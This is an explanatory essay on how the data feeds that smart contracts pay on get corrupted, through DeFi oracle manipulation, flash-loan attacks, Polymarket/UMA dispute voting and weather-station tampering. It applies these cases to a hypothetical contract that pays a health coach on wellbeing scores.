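The attacker needed little money in comparison. Bitquery found that the attacker pledged $5 million in real dollars and that another $1.4 million was enough to raise TONIC's price nearly 300-fold, though TRM puts the rise at about 100-fold. The attacker borrowed the $1.4 million from Tectonic, so lenders' money funded the purchases that led to their pools being emptied.

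About $9.19 million had left Cronos before the network's operators halted it and reversed the rest. The attacker therefore kept 7.6 per cent of the proceeds and still made a profit. The reversal also restored the $5 million deposit, but even if the deposit had been lost, keeping a little over 4 per cent of the proceeds would have covered it.

Tectonic gained almost nothing from accepting TONIC as collateral, yet doing so put everything in its pools at risk. Users pledged $25,997 of it in all of August, which supports about $5,200 of loans at a collateral factor of 20 per cent. Tectonic had accepted TONIC for four and a half years, but, as with Campbell's census, a long record was weak evidence of safety.

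The false price was also easy to see, but the contract kept lending against it. In the 17 minutes around the manipulation, Bitquery counted 638 trades from 236 addresses in one TONIC trading pool, and only three were the attacker's. Most of the others seem to have been automated traders reacting to the false price.

### A reported warning at Nostra

Two and a half weeks later, something similar happened to Nostra, a lending service on the Starknet blockchain. On 17 September 2026 Nostra announced that one account had borrowed about $3.5 million because Nostra's price feed overstated the price of NSTR, the service's own token. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026), an article on a site that covers DeFi thefts, cites outside estimates that all the NSTR in circulation was worth about $550,000 that morning, less than a sixth of the loan. One independent researcher calculated that the feed's price was about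 8,306 times the real one, and that the collateral was worth $421.

The distorted quote apparently came from a small, newly created trading pool. The oracle, run by the company Pragma, blended it with a genuine quote, so the measurement chain failed at the combining step. Averaging two quotes offers little protection when one is far off. If one is right and the other is 1,000 times too high, the average is still about 500 times too high.

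Pragma says it had warned Nostra that the feed was high-risk. The claim needs some caution because Pragma supplied the feed and has a reputation to protect, and Nostra had not published its promised post-mortem when Rekt wrote on 23 September. But Nostra had already had trouble with prices in March 2025, when it paused borrowing against two other tokens after its oracle overstated their value roughly threefold. It admitted that it had no fallback price source.

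If Nostra was given the warning, it knew of the risk before the failure. A lending service earns nothing from a token it refuses to accept, and its own token is especially awkward to refuse. A company whose fees depend on a flattering wellbeing measure would be similarly reluctant to drop it.

### Accepting a false message

An attacker who can forge a price does not need to move a market. Oracle suppliers digitally sign their price messages, and a program called a verifier checks the signature before a contract uses the price. On 10 July 2026, an attacker exploited Bonzo Lend, a lending service on the Hedera network, when a verifier supplied by the oracle company Supra accepted a message without a valid signature.

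The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026) gives the figures from Bonzo's preliminary incident report. The attacker pledged 250 units of a token called SAUCE, worth about $3.50 at the prices in the report. The false message overstated SAUCE's price by a factor of roughly a trillion, and within seconds the attacker had borrowed about $9.05 million. Someone using a second wallet borrowed about $1 million more while the false price stood, then contacted Bonzo and said they would return the money. A genuine update restored the price after 45 minutes.

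Nobody had stolen a signing key, and SAUCE's real market had not moved, so a deeper market would have made no difference. Reporting a price a trillion times too high would also have cost the attacker no more than reporting one ten times too high. In the condition sR > C, the cost of a forged message stays the same as the lie grows, so it no longer limits the size of the lie as it does in the health-coach model.

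Supra acknowledged the flaw in its verifier and fixed it. Bonzo's lending code was not at fault, and Hedera said its core network was not either. BlockSec's *~$36M Lost* (2026), a security firm's summary of that week's attacks, concludes that the failures lay in the surrounding infrastructure, not in core protocol logic. Bonzo and its users still bore the loss. Bonzo promised to reimburse its users with support from the Hedera Foundation, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bonzo Lend exploited for $9 million in oracle attack*.

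### Breaking into the systems that supply the price

Five days later, on 15 July 2026, an attacker used a false bitcoin price to take 23.75 million USDC, a token meant to be worth one dollar, from the exchange Ostium. Bitcoin has one of the deepest markets in crypto, so a purchase of ordinary size could not have moved its price far enough for this attack.

Ostium lets traders bet on price changes and pays the winners from a common vault funded by outside investors. According to its post-mortem, reported in The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026), an attacker gained access to company systems outside the blockchain and used them to submit false bitcoin prices. Ostium found no evidence of a flaw in its smart contracts or of a breach of the keys that govern them. The vault's investors bore the loss, while traders' deposits were unaffected. Automated monitoring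 eventually stopped further withdrawals, and trading resumed on 23 July.

One part of the attack turned a deposit of about 1,000 USDC into about 11.86 million, according to DeFiprime's *The Ostium Exploit*. The deposit doesn't include the effort of breaking in, which leaves no trace on the ledger. DeFiprime, writing before the post-mortem, pointed out that the public record showed the false prices but not how the attacker had been able to deliver them, which only Ostium could establish. The security auditor Zellic, in *Ostium Labs*, says the exchange took some prices from Chainlink, an outside oracle network, and others from its own price service. To estimate C for a feed like the exchange's own, an outsider has to know how well a private company guards its servers.

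Ostium's payment rule is the closest of these cases to the health coach's, because it pays for the change between two readings. In the trades that DeFiprime describes, the contract recorded bitcoin at an absurd $5,000 at the start and near $60,000 at the end. A wellbeing contract has the same weakness. Suppose the coach's users actually average 6.0 both at the start and six months later. If the operator reports a starting average of 5.6, the contract calculates a rise of 0.4 points and pays the full $20,000. Medicare's ACCESS programme is open to the same trick in principle.

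### How common are these attacks?

TRM Labs had counted 32 price-manipulation exploits in 2026 when it wrote about Tectonic, more than in any previous full year. These exploits made up about one in eight hacks, up from one in 17 in 2022, but their share of the money stolen stayed flat.

TRM sells services for tracing stolen crypto and advertises them in its article, so it has a commercial interest in alarming totals. Its early estimate of $75 million for the Tectonic attack was also well short of the amount in Cronos's post-mortem. Using that estimate, TRM ranked the attack third among price manipulations, behind Mango Markets and a May 2025 attack on the exchange Cetus. By the amount borrowed, $120.4 million, it was larger than the Mango attack.

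The count also depends on how the attack is defined. TRM defines it as moving a token's market price and then using that price against a service that relies on it. Nobody moved a market at Bonzo or Ostium, so a strict reading excludes both, and a count of all cases involving false prices could be higher. Some cases are also hard to classify. In April 2026 thieves took about $285 million from the trading service Drift, partly by inventing a token with a fake price history, but TRM considers the critical failures to be the deception of people who held signing keys and a change to the service's governance that took effect without delay.

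TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counts 207 hacks of all kinds in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier. This general growth could explain a record number of price manipulations, but not their larger share of the total. The median loss was about $219,000. Attacks that compromised the systems, credentials and signing keys that control assets made up about 15 per cent of incidents but 76 per cent of losses. That category is much wider than price feeds, but the figures suggest that attackers can steal far more by breaking into the systems behind a contract than by manipulating its inputs.

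None of these figures gives the chance that a particular feed will fail in a given year. Estimating that would require knowing how many feeds are in use, how much money depends on each, and how many attacks were unsuccessful. Unsuccessful attacks seldom make the news.

### What carries over to other contracts

The lending and trading contracts in these cases mostly ran as written, so auditing a wellbeing contract's payment code would not be enough to protect it from similar manipulation.

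The cases also show that the cost of corrupting a feed should be compared with the most money the feed could release, which may be far more than it normally does. TONIC supported a few thousand dollars of ordinary loans and then released $120.4 million. If several contracts read the same feed, an attacker can collect from all of them, so the sum to protect is their combined payout. A designer who checks each contract separately could find every one too small to be worth attacking, even though their combined payout makes the feed well worth corrupting.

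For the health coach, that sum grows with the number of users. A false rise of 0.4 points is worth $20,000 with 1,000 users and $200 million with 10 million. Persuading 10 million people to give higher answers probably costs more than persuading 1,000, even for software, but forging the survey firm's final report or breaking into its server costs about the same in both cases. A pilot with small payments may therefore attract no attackers until the programme expands, even though the measurement chain and its security stay the same.

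Protection against one kind of corruption may also do nothing against another. Surveying more users reduces the effect of each answer, much as a deeper market reduces the effect of each trade. A deeper market would have helped Tectonic, but not Bonzo or Ostium, where the attackers supplied the price directly without touching the market.

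## What do flash loans add?

A deep market protects a price feed partly because few people have enough money to move the price. Flash loans weaken that protection by letting someone with almost no money borrow hundreds of millions of dollars for the length of a single blockchain transaction.

### How a lender can lend without security

A blockchain transaction can bundle many operations, such as a loan, several trades and a repayment, and the network carries out either all of them or none. A flash loan uses this rule, as Mandin (2025) explains in *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets*, a Bank of Canada staff paper. If the borrower has not returned the money by the end of the transaction, the network cancels the whole bundle, including the loan.

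An ordinary lender worries that a borrower will disappear with the money, but a flash loan leaves no time for that. The lender therefore needs no collateral, proof of income or even a name, and a large loan is no riskier than a small one. An AI agent with a crypto wallet can borrow this way as easily as a person can. The lender's main remaining risk is a flaw in the software. In *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020) note that anyone could borrow an entire pool at any time, and the largest pool then held more than $1 billion.

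The same rule protects the borrower. If the trades do not bring in enough to repay the loan, the network undoes the trades too. The borrower loses only the transaction processing fee, and the lender charges a commission only if the transaction succeeds, according to a post on the Bank of England's staff blog (Saggers, Alemu and Mnohoghitnei, *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi*).

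This changes which attacks are worth trying. In the earlier condition, an attack pays when sR > C, where sR is what the attacker expects to keep and C is the cost of corrupting the price. Now let p be the chance that the attack works. An attacker who spends C before knowing the result expects to make psR − C. If a failed attempt costs only the network fee, g, the expectation is

p(sR − C) − g.

Suppose an attack costs $200,000, brings in $1 million if it works, and works one time in ten. With the attacker's own money, each attempt loses $100,000 on average. With a flash loan, a failed attempt is cancelled and the $200,000 is refunded, so after a $100 fee per attempt, the average gain is $79,900. The cancellation refunds only what the attacker spends inside the transaction, not the weeks spent looking for a flaw or breaking into a server.

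Most flash loans are legitimate. Mandin counts about 10 million of them in 2024, worth more than $2 trillion in total. Since 2020, over three quarters have funded arbitrage, which means buying an asset in one market and selling it for more in another, and which brings prices back into line. Flash loans suit people who wait for rare opportunities, because these people don't have to keep money idle. If money can earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere, keeping $1 million ready costs $50,000 a year. Borrowing it once, at the 0.09 per cent that the lending service Aave charged in 2020, costs $900 plus the network fee. An attacker waiting for a badly designed contract to exploit saves just as much.

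### The second bZx attack

Aave made the first flash loan in January 2020, for $33.10. A month later, attackers used flash loans twice in four days against bZx, a DeFi lending and trading service. Qin and colleagues reconstructed both attacks from the ledger.

In the second attack, on 18 February, the attacker manipulated the price of sUSD, a token that tracks the dollar. bZx took that price from small exchanges. The attacker borrowed 7,500 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and used part of it to buy sUSD. The reported price of one ether fell from 268.30 to 108.44 sUSD, while services that used other prices were unaffected. bZx's price for sUSD was now about 2.5 times its real value. Because bZx lent up to two thirds of the reported value of collateral, borrowing and not repaying was profitable once the reported value exceeded 1.5 times the real value.

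The attacker paid 4,418 ether for sUSD worth about 4,099 ether, and bZx lent 6,799 ether against it. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker kept a profit of 2,381.41 ether. That was about 5,700 times the network fee of 0.42 ether ($118.79), which is what the attempt would have cost if it had failed.

With the flash loan, C, the cost of distorting the price, was still 4,418 ether: the abandoned collateral plus about 319 ether lost in moving the price. But the attacker no longer had to own that much beforehand. Qin and colleagues write that flash loans "democratize the attack".

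### Makina, six years later

On 20 January 2026 an attacker used a flash loan of $280 million in USDC to exploit a Makina Finance pool that held about $5 million. The Block's *Makina Finance suffers $5 million stablecoin pool exploit* (2026) reports that the security firm CertiK found the attacker had manipulated the oracle that priced the pool's assets. Estimates of the loss ranged from $4.13 million to $5.1 million. The contract relied on a price that borrowed money could change within one transaction, as bZx's had six years earlier.

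The loan was 56 times the size of the pool, but that imbalance doesn't matter when the money costs next to nothing to borrow. A designer might have counted on the imbalance for protection, since nobody would normally put up $280 million of their own money to steal $5 million. Saggers and colleagues list an even more lopsided case from June 2022, when an attacker borrowed $609 million and took $5.8 million from the lending service Inverse Finance.

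Flash loans also create competition between attackers. An attack that requires no wealth is open to anyone who spots it in time, which reduces s, the share that its inventor can expect to keep. At Makina, most of the proceeds went to a block builder, an operator that arranges transactions into blocks. According to AMBCrypto's *Makina recovers majority of funds from exploit* (2026), security tools had flagged suspicious activity shortly before the theft, but a second party's automated trading program carried it out. The builder returned about 920 of the 1,299 ether taken and kept a 10 per cent bounty on its own share.

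### Borrowed votes at Beanstalk

Some services let the holders of a token vote on changes to the rules or on what to do with the money. Borrowed tokens can carry votes too. Beanstalk, a service that issued a dollar-tracking token, lost its funds through a vote made with borrowed tokens on 17 April 2022.

Under Beanstalk's rules, a two-thirds majority could pass an emergency proposal 24 hours after it was made. The attacker proposed handing over the system's funds and waited out the 24 hours. The attacker then used about $1 billion in flash loans to briefly acquire more than two thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, took the money and repaid the loans. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) explains that the wait applied only to the proposal, and newly acquired tokens could vote at once.

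Reports usually put the damage from the Beanstalk attack at $182 million. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on organisations that govern themselves by token voting, puts the attacker's profit at about $76 million. By Beanstalk's own account, on the podcast Mission DeFi, the attacker drained a little under $77 million, which was everything in the system except Beanstalk's own tokens. The larger figure therefore seems to include tokens that were worth little to the attacker once the system had collapsed.

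The attacker's votes were genuine, because the attacker held the tokens when the contract counted them, just as the trades behind bZx's price were genuine. Beanstalk's developers admitted in a statement quoted by The Paypers, a payments news site, that they had not used a "flash loan resistant measure" of support. An outside firm had audited the contracts, but it finished before the developers added the vulnerable feature.

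### Have price feeds become safer?

In a study for the *Journal of Financial Crime*, which Chowdhary (2026) describes in *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits*, Tim Hall and Remo Stieger found 72 flash-loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with total losses of $1.211 billion. Over the same period they counted 254 successful DeFi attacks of all kinds, with losses of $6.568 billion. By those figures, the average flash-loan attack took about $17 million and the average attack without one about $29 million, so attackers can steal large sums without flash loans.

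Hall and Stieger divided the attacks into those that manipulated a price feed and those that exploited flaws in a service's logic, such as rules that credit a user with too much. Logic flaws accounted for 28 per cent of flash-loan losses up to January 2022 and 55 per cent afterwards. This increase may not mean that price feeds had improved and attackers had switched to logic flaws.

The share of losses due to logic flaws can rise without any improvement in price feeds. Suppose price manipulation cost $72 million in an early period and logic flaws $28 million. If price manipulation cost $72 million again in the next period while losses from logic flaws rose to $88 million, the share due to logic flaws would rise from 28 to 55 per cent.

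A few large thefts also strongly affect these shares, because they are shares of money and not of the number of attacks. The study includes one governance attack that cost $181 million, evidently Beanstalk. If half of the $1.211 billion came from each period, and the study classed Beanstalk as a logic flaw, removing that one theft would lower the later share from 55 per cent to about 36. Counting only what the Beanstalk attacker gained would also lower it.

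The line between the two categories is also not always clear. In the first bZx attack, three days before the second, the attacker distorted a market price and made 1,193.69 ether. According to Qin and colleagues, bZx's code already contained a check that would have stopped the attack, but the code did not run it properly. One could fairly blame the loss on either the distorted price or the faulty logic.

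Other evidence suggests that the weakness persists. *Root Cause of $1 Billion Loss in Smart Contract Real-World Attacks* (2025), a review of published research and past attacks, calls prices that can change within one transaction "a major weak point". Makina's pool relied on such a price 18 months after the period Hall and Stieger studied had ended. Their study also leaves out price manipulation without flash loans, so it would miss attackers who had switched to slower methods.

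The shift does show that a good price feed is not enough. A borrower can use a flash loan to exploit any rule that acts on a quantity they can change for a moment, such as a vote count or a pool's balance. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that an unchanged contract can become unsafe when trading thins out or its oracle is slow to update. A contract that passed its audit may therefore need checking again as the markets around it change.

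Hall and Stieger call the threat significant "but not existential". Losses exceeded 0.5 per cent of the value borrowed through flash loans in only one six-month period. That proportion is reassuring about flash loans as a financial service, but it is a poor measure of the risk to a particular contract, because most of the value borrowed funds harmless arbitrage.

### Slow measurements and fast money

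Mandin points out that borrowers can do only so much with a flash loan because they must repay it within one transaction. This seems to rule out using one to corrupt a wellbeing survey. The health coach's users answer a question every week for six months, and a flash loan lasts seconds at most. The operator could bribe users with ordinary money, but it would lose the loan's two advantages, free capital and cheap failure. It would have to pay users before it knew whether the scheme would work, and the network would not refund the bribes if it failed. No research appears to have tested this directly, but it follows from how the loans work.

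A flash loan is a threat only where the contract reads a figure that someone can change just before the reading. A survey average that a firm has already recorded on the ledger is not such a figure, but other parts of the same contract might be:

- **A market price.** The coach's contract might promise $20,000 but pay in a token, using the market price to work out how many tokens to send. If the token is really worth $1, the operator should get 20,000. A reported price of 40 cents would raise that to 50,000, even though every user had answered the survey honestly.
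- **A vote.** Token holders might choose the survey firm, rule on a disputed result or change the rate of pay. If newly acquired tokens count immediately, the contract has Beanstalk's weakness.
- **A bond.** A flash loan cannot fund a deposit that the contract keeps for months, because the borrower has to return the money at once. But if the contract only checks how much a reporter has deposited at the moment of reporting, borrowed money might pass the check.

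Rules that make people hold tokens or deposits for longer can shut out flash loans, but not people who have their own money or enough collateral for an ordinary loan. Feichtinger and colleagues describe two attempts to take over Indexed Finance, a portfolio-management service, in November 2023. The first attacker spent ten hours buying voting tokens on the open market, and other holders narrowly voted down the takeover. Six days later, a second attacker bought more tokens than the first. The two sides eventually negotiated, and the second attacker withdrew the proposal for about $10,000.

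Feichtinger and colleagues also compared the assets of 26 token-governed organisations with the value of their tokens registered for voting. The assets were worth more fairly often, but seldom when the organisation's own tokens were excluded. Those tokens would probably lose value after a hostile vote, but a wellbeing contract might hold mostly dollars, which would not. If it held $20 million and a majority of the votes cost $5 million, an attacker could buy the votes outright and still profit even if they became worthless.

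## What happens when a payout depends on a fact in the world?

The attacks on lending services relied on false prices. A wellbeing contract would pay on a fact about people, which nobody can change by trading. Prediction markets are a closer test because they settle bets on facts, such as the day's highest temperature in Paris. On Polymarket, one of the largest, a "Yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "No" contract pays $1 if it doesn't happen and nothing if it does. According to ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), people had wagered $54.4 billion on the 435,672 Polymarket markets that had settled by mid-March 2026.

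A false answer can be very profitable. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that contracts on the losing side may trade for almost nothing once the outcome is clear. Someone who bought 100,000 of them at two cents each would spend $2,000, and would collect $100,000 if the oracle then reported the wrong outcome.

### How an optimistic oracle settles a bet

A price feed can settle a bet on bitcoin, but it can't settle a bet on whether a president wore a suit. For questions like that, Polymarket has relied since 2022 on UMA, a separate service. UMA runs an optimistic oracle, which accepts a proposed answer unless somebody disputes it in time. The process has up to four steps:

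1. Somebody proposes an answer and deposits a bond, typically $750.
2. For a set time, between two hours and two days, others can dispute the answer by depositing an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands and the smart contract pays out.
3. A first dispute normally cancels the request and opens a new one, and somebody proposes an answer again.
4. If somebody disputes that answer too, holders of UMA's token vote, with one vote per token. Voting lasts two to four days. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to voters on the winning side.

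Liu and colleagues give the size of the bonds, and *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives the time limits. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) traced the cancelled and reopened requests on the public ledger. He also found that a newer version of the oracle, in use since August 2025, can restrict proposals to an approved list of accounts. Proposing had become a specialist's job in any case, and one account made 45 per cent of the proposals on that version in November 2025.

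The system depends on somebody checking each proposal. Suppose a successful challenger receives the proposer's whole $750 bond, and one proposal in 100 is wrong. If looking up a football score costs $1 of somebody's time, checking 100 proposals costs $100 and brings in $750. But if checking the health coach's score means interviewing 100 users again at $20 each, one check costs $2,000, and nobody would do it for a $750 bond even if every proposal were wrong.

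Polymarket also gets a lot of free checking from its bettors, who lose money if the answer is wrong. Nobody bets against the health coach, so only the payer loses directly from a false score, and the payer can't see the users' lives.

### Disputes are rare, but they involve large sums

Most bets settle without a dispute. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes among about 159,400 first proposals up to 30 November 2025, or 1 per cent. Only 253 of the replacement proposals were disputed as well. Polymarket told Barron's that 0.21 per cent of its markets had gone to a vote in the previous 12 months (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*).

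Many of the votes were about timing, not fraud. Liu and colleagues reviewed 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54 per cent ended with the verdict "too early", meaning that somebody had proposed an answer before the market's rules allowed one.

The published counts are hard to reconcile. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* cites a May 2026 Bloomberg analysis that found nearly 2,000 Polymarket contracts had gone through UMA's dispute process in a year. If those were 0.21 per cent of all markets, Polymarket would have run about 950,000 markets that year, more than twice ACDC's total since 2021. Some of the 2,000 disputes may have ended before a vote, or the sources may count markets differently. By any of these figures, disputes affect a small share of markets.

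Disputes affect a larger share of the money than of the markets. Bloomberg found that 230 disputed contracts settled in April 2026 alone, with more than $1 billion in total trading, or an average of over $4.3 million each. ACDC's totals average about $125,000 per market. The comparison is rough, because markets have grown since 2021 and the two sources may not measure trading in the same way. Still, a roughly 35-fold difference suggests that disputes are more common where more money is at stake.

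A lack of dispute is also weak evidence that an answer is true. If the rules name a particular thermometer and somebody has tampered with it, a proposer who copies its reading has followed the rules.

### Tampering with the instrument

An automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris recorded a sudden rise of 4°C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and another of 5°C on 15 April. Each rise produced the highest reading of the day, and Polymarket used that station to settle bets on the daily high in Paris. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that bets on the two days totalled about $1.4 million, and that each day drew more than double the usual amount.

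On 15 April the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C and was falling when the reading jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. No other station in the area recorded the rise, according to an analysis cited in Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). One trader made $21,398 in profit on a $119 bet that day and later deleted the account. On 6 April a recently opened account had turned $735 into nearly $14,000, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*.

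The French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police, alleging tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that it based the complaint on physical findings at one of its instruments as well as on the readings. CNN reported, in a story carried by KEYT, that an inquiry was under way and the cause was still unconfirmed. The tampering remains an allegation, because winning an unlikely bet doesn't prove that the bettor touched the station, and the reports from April mention no charges.

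Polymarket did not answer reporters' questions about the bets. From 19 April it settled bets on Paris temperatures using a station at another airport, Le Bourget. The bets no longer rely on the suspect instrument, but they apparently still depend on a single one.

They also still depend on the day's highest reading, which makes a short disturbance unusually valuable. A thermometer that reads 5°C too high for half an hour can raise the day's maximum by several degrees, but it raises the 24-hour average by only about 0.1°C. The health coach's contract uses an average, which gives it some protection against a single false reading.

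Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist, was among those who reported the odd readings. His company certifies weather data at the airport for insurance policies that pay out automatically under set conditions, so he was already watching the station. He told DL News that weather stations are "designed to measure the atmosphere, not to resist deliberate interference". Pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings, and Hallali warned that errors could be dangerous. The bets had given people a reason to tamper with an instrument that others needed for their safety. A contract that paid on patients' depression scores might similarly give people a reason to tamper with records that doctors use to choose a treatment.

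A US federal insurance programme pays ranchers when measured rainfall in their area falls below normal, whether or not their own pasture has suffered. According to prosecutors, two Colorado ranchers took part in a scheme to make rain gauges record too little rain in 2016 and 2017. They pleaded guilty to conspiracy and agreed to pay more than $6 million in restitution and civil settlements.

Insurance of this kind is cheap to run because nobody has to visit a ranch and assess the loss, but that also means there is no assessor who might notice that the grass is green. A false reading can trigger payments to every insured rancher nearby, including honest ones, so the insurer may lose much more than the cheat gains. Similar motives can arise without insurance, as when officials tampered with pollution monitors to improve their own results.

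### Pressure on the people who report

Many bets depend on what a journalist or a research group publishes. Insurance Journal's article on the Paris station mentions an Israeli journalist who said in 2026 that Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. That is his own account, but bettors do have a motive to apply such pressure, since they may gain a great deal from one changed detail. The journalist takes no part in the bet, may not know about it until the messages arrive, and has no bond or contract that protects the accuracy of the report.

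The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, publishes maps of the fighting in Ukraine that Polymarket has used to settle bets. In November 2025 its map briefly showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad, around the deadline for a bet on whether Russia would capture the town. The institute removed the edit and said it was unauthorised. No court has found that anybody made the edit to win a bet.

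If the institute corrects a map the next day, ordinary readers lose little, but a smart contract may already have paid out and cannot recover the money unless its designers built in a way to do so. A contract that pays on published facts therefore needs a delay long enough for its sources to catch their mistakes.

The reporters in a wellbeing contract would include survey interviewers and perhaps therapists whose notes feed into a score. Few would expect pressure from someone whose income depended on a particular answer.

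### Voters with bets of their own

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April, with about $7 million traded. Somebody proposed resolving it as "Yes" although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. Others disputed the proposal, but the vote still ended in "Yes". Polymarket called the episode unprecedented. Liu and colleagues use it to show that a payout can be wrong even when anybody can check the evidence.

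A UMA voter loses tokens for voting with the minority, even when the minority is right. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) point out in *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* that this rewards voters for predicting how others will vote. The system often works because the truth is the obvious answer to agree on. But voters who see large holders backing a false answer have a reason to join them.

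A few holders have enough votes to affect the outcome of a dispute. Rahman and colleagues report that in October 2025, five wallets controlled 45.6 per cent of the votes and 13 controlled more than the 65 per cent needed to pass an answer. A Wall Street Journal investigation in May 2026, summarised in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. It also found that at least 60 per cent of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the outcome.

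For Barron's, Devor drew a random sample of 50 votes from a four-month period, and in 36 of them (72 per cent) some voters had active bets on the question. All of those voters voted in line with their bets. The difference between 72 per cent and one in five probably reflects different periods and different ways of linking wallets to accounts.

Honest voters would produce something close to this perfect match between bets and votes, because someone who believes that the answer is "Yes" will bet on "Yes" and then vote for it. The match shows that voters had a conflict of interest. To show that the conflict changed their votes, a researcher would need cases where voters backed an answer they knew to be false.

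UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". Polymarket replied that voters lose tokens for incorrect votes, which discourages them from voting against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they hold. That argument holds for a small voter who can't change the result, but not for a group large enough to win, because UMA's rules treat the winning answer as correct and penalise those who voted against it.

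One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted to the Journal that he regularly voted on markets in which he had bets. UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, had removed him over allegations of market manipulation. He argued that the only alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest". He had a point, because people with money on an obscure question are often the ones who have studied it. The health coach's contract has the same difficulty, since the people who know most about whether the coach helped are its users and its operator, and the operator wants a high score.

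Liu and colleagues examined whether a result would be worth buying by comparing the money in outstanding contracts with the value of the tokens that voters had staked. In 24 of the 3,029 disputed markets they could measure (less than 1 per cent), the possible gain from a false answer was larger than the stake needed to control the vote. This estimate could be too high or too low.

It may overstate the danger, because an attacker would seldom own all the contracts that a false answer made valuable. It may also understate the danger, because it counts the attacker's whole stake as lost. Under UMA's rules, a winning majority keeps its stake and loses money only if a scandal lowers the token's price. Suppose an attacker needs $15 million worth of tokens to control a vote, and the price falls by a fifth afterwards. The attacker loses $3 million, so they would profit from any false answer worth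 more than that to them.

The value of the tokens has no fixed relation to the value of the bets. When Barron's published its article in May 2026, all UMA tokens were worth about $46 million. Their price had fallen 98 per cent from its peak in 2021, while Polymarket's trading had grown enormously. If wellbeing contracts relied on a similar vote, they could become less secure in the same way, even if their rules stayed the same.

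### Disputes over wording

Some disputes arise even when everybody agrees on what happened. Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. In June he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit. In July UMA's voters settled the market as "No", which infuriated people who had bet on "Yes". The Defiant, a site that covers decentralised finance, reported $237 million of trading in that market.

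Other markets have raised the same problem:

- In December 2025 traders disagreed over a question about Polymarket itself, namely whether it would launch its US platform before the end of the year. Bloomberg's *Polymarket is struggling with a $59 million bet about itself* (2025) describes it as a question meant to have a simple yes-or-no answer.
- In June 2026 a $345 million market stalled over whether an interim agreement with Iran amounted to "permanent" peace, as Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.
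- The company Strategy sold bitcoin in May 2026, before a market's deadline, but announced the sale afterwards. Liu and colleagues mention the case among the disputes over how to read the rules, and traders sued Polymarket over the ruling of "No".

Bonds and penalties do little when people can't agree on which answer is false, because they work by making false answers costly. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous markets from their security guarantee for this reason.

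Polymarket sometimes issues official clarifications. Nechepurenko found 1,549 of them up to November 2025, affecting 1,350 questions. Most came before anybody had proposed an answer, but a few came after a dispute had begun. In 2026 a clarification seems to have decided a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March. Trump had told reporters that they had talked. When a voter with about 10 per cent of the votes announced support for "Yes" on the chat service Discord, the odds rose to 96.5 per cent without any fresh news of a conversation. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus among credible reports that the two had spoken. Devor reports that dozens of voters switched, and the market settled as "No".

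Polymarket has also overruled the voters. In 2024 they decided the evidence did not show that Trump's son Barron had helped launch a crypto token. Lambur told DL News that the question was ambiguous and "No" was "the least bad answer", but Polymarket rejected the result. So the company can still make the final decision when it chooses to. Users of a contract with no such company behind it would have had to accept both votes.

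The health coach's contract could easily be ambiguous about users who stop answering the weekly question. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 users stop, and their last answers average 5.4, while the other 800 finish with an average of 6.4. If the contract excludes the people who left, the average has risen by 0.4 and the operator earns $20,000. If it counts their last answers, the average is 6.2 and the operator earns $10,000. A contract that says only "the average of the users" supports either reading.

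### What Polymarket has changed

In August 2026 Polymarket began settling its markets on seven cryptocurrencies using a time-weighted average price. Carter (2026) explains in *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation* that briefly pushing the price at the moment of settlement now has less effect on the result. Averaging works for prices, which a computer can read every second, but it doesn't help with a question that has one answer, such as whether two governments signed an agreement.

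The token vote has proved harder to replace. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and promised improvements, and researchers have proposed alternatives, including AI judges and a second review above the vote. Polymarket's separate US platform doesn't use UMA. In October 2026, *Whether Is Not When* (2026) still described a sequence of proposal, dispute and token vote on the international platform, which handles most of the trading. *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) reported that Polymarket was testing a new version of its software with "modular oracles" that month. This might make it easier to use different oracles for different questions, but it would not by itself ensure honest answers from any of them.

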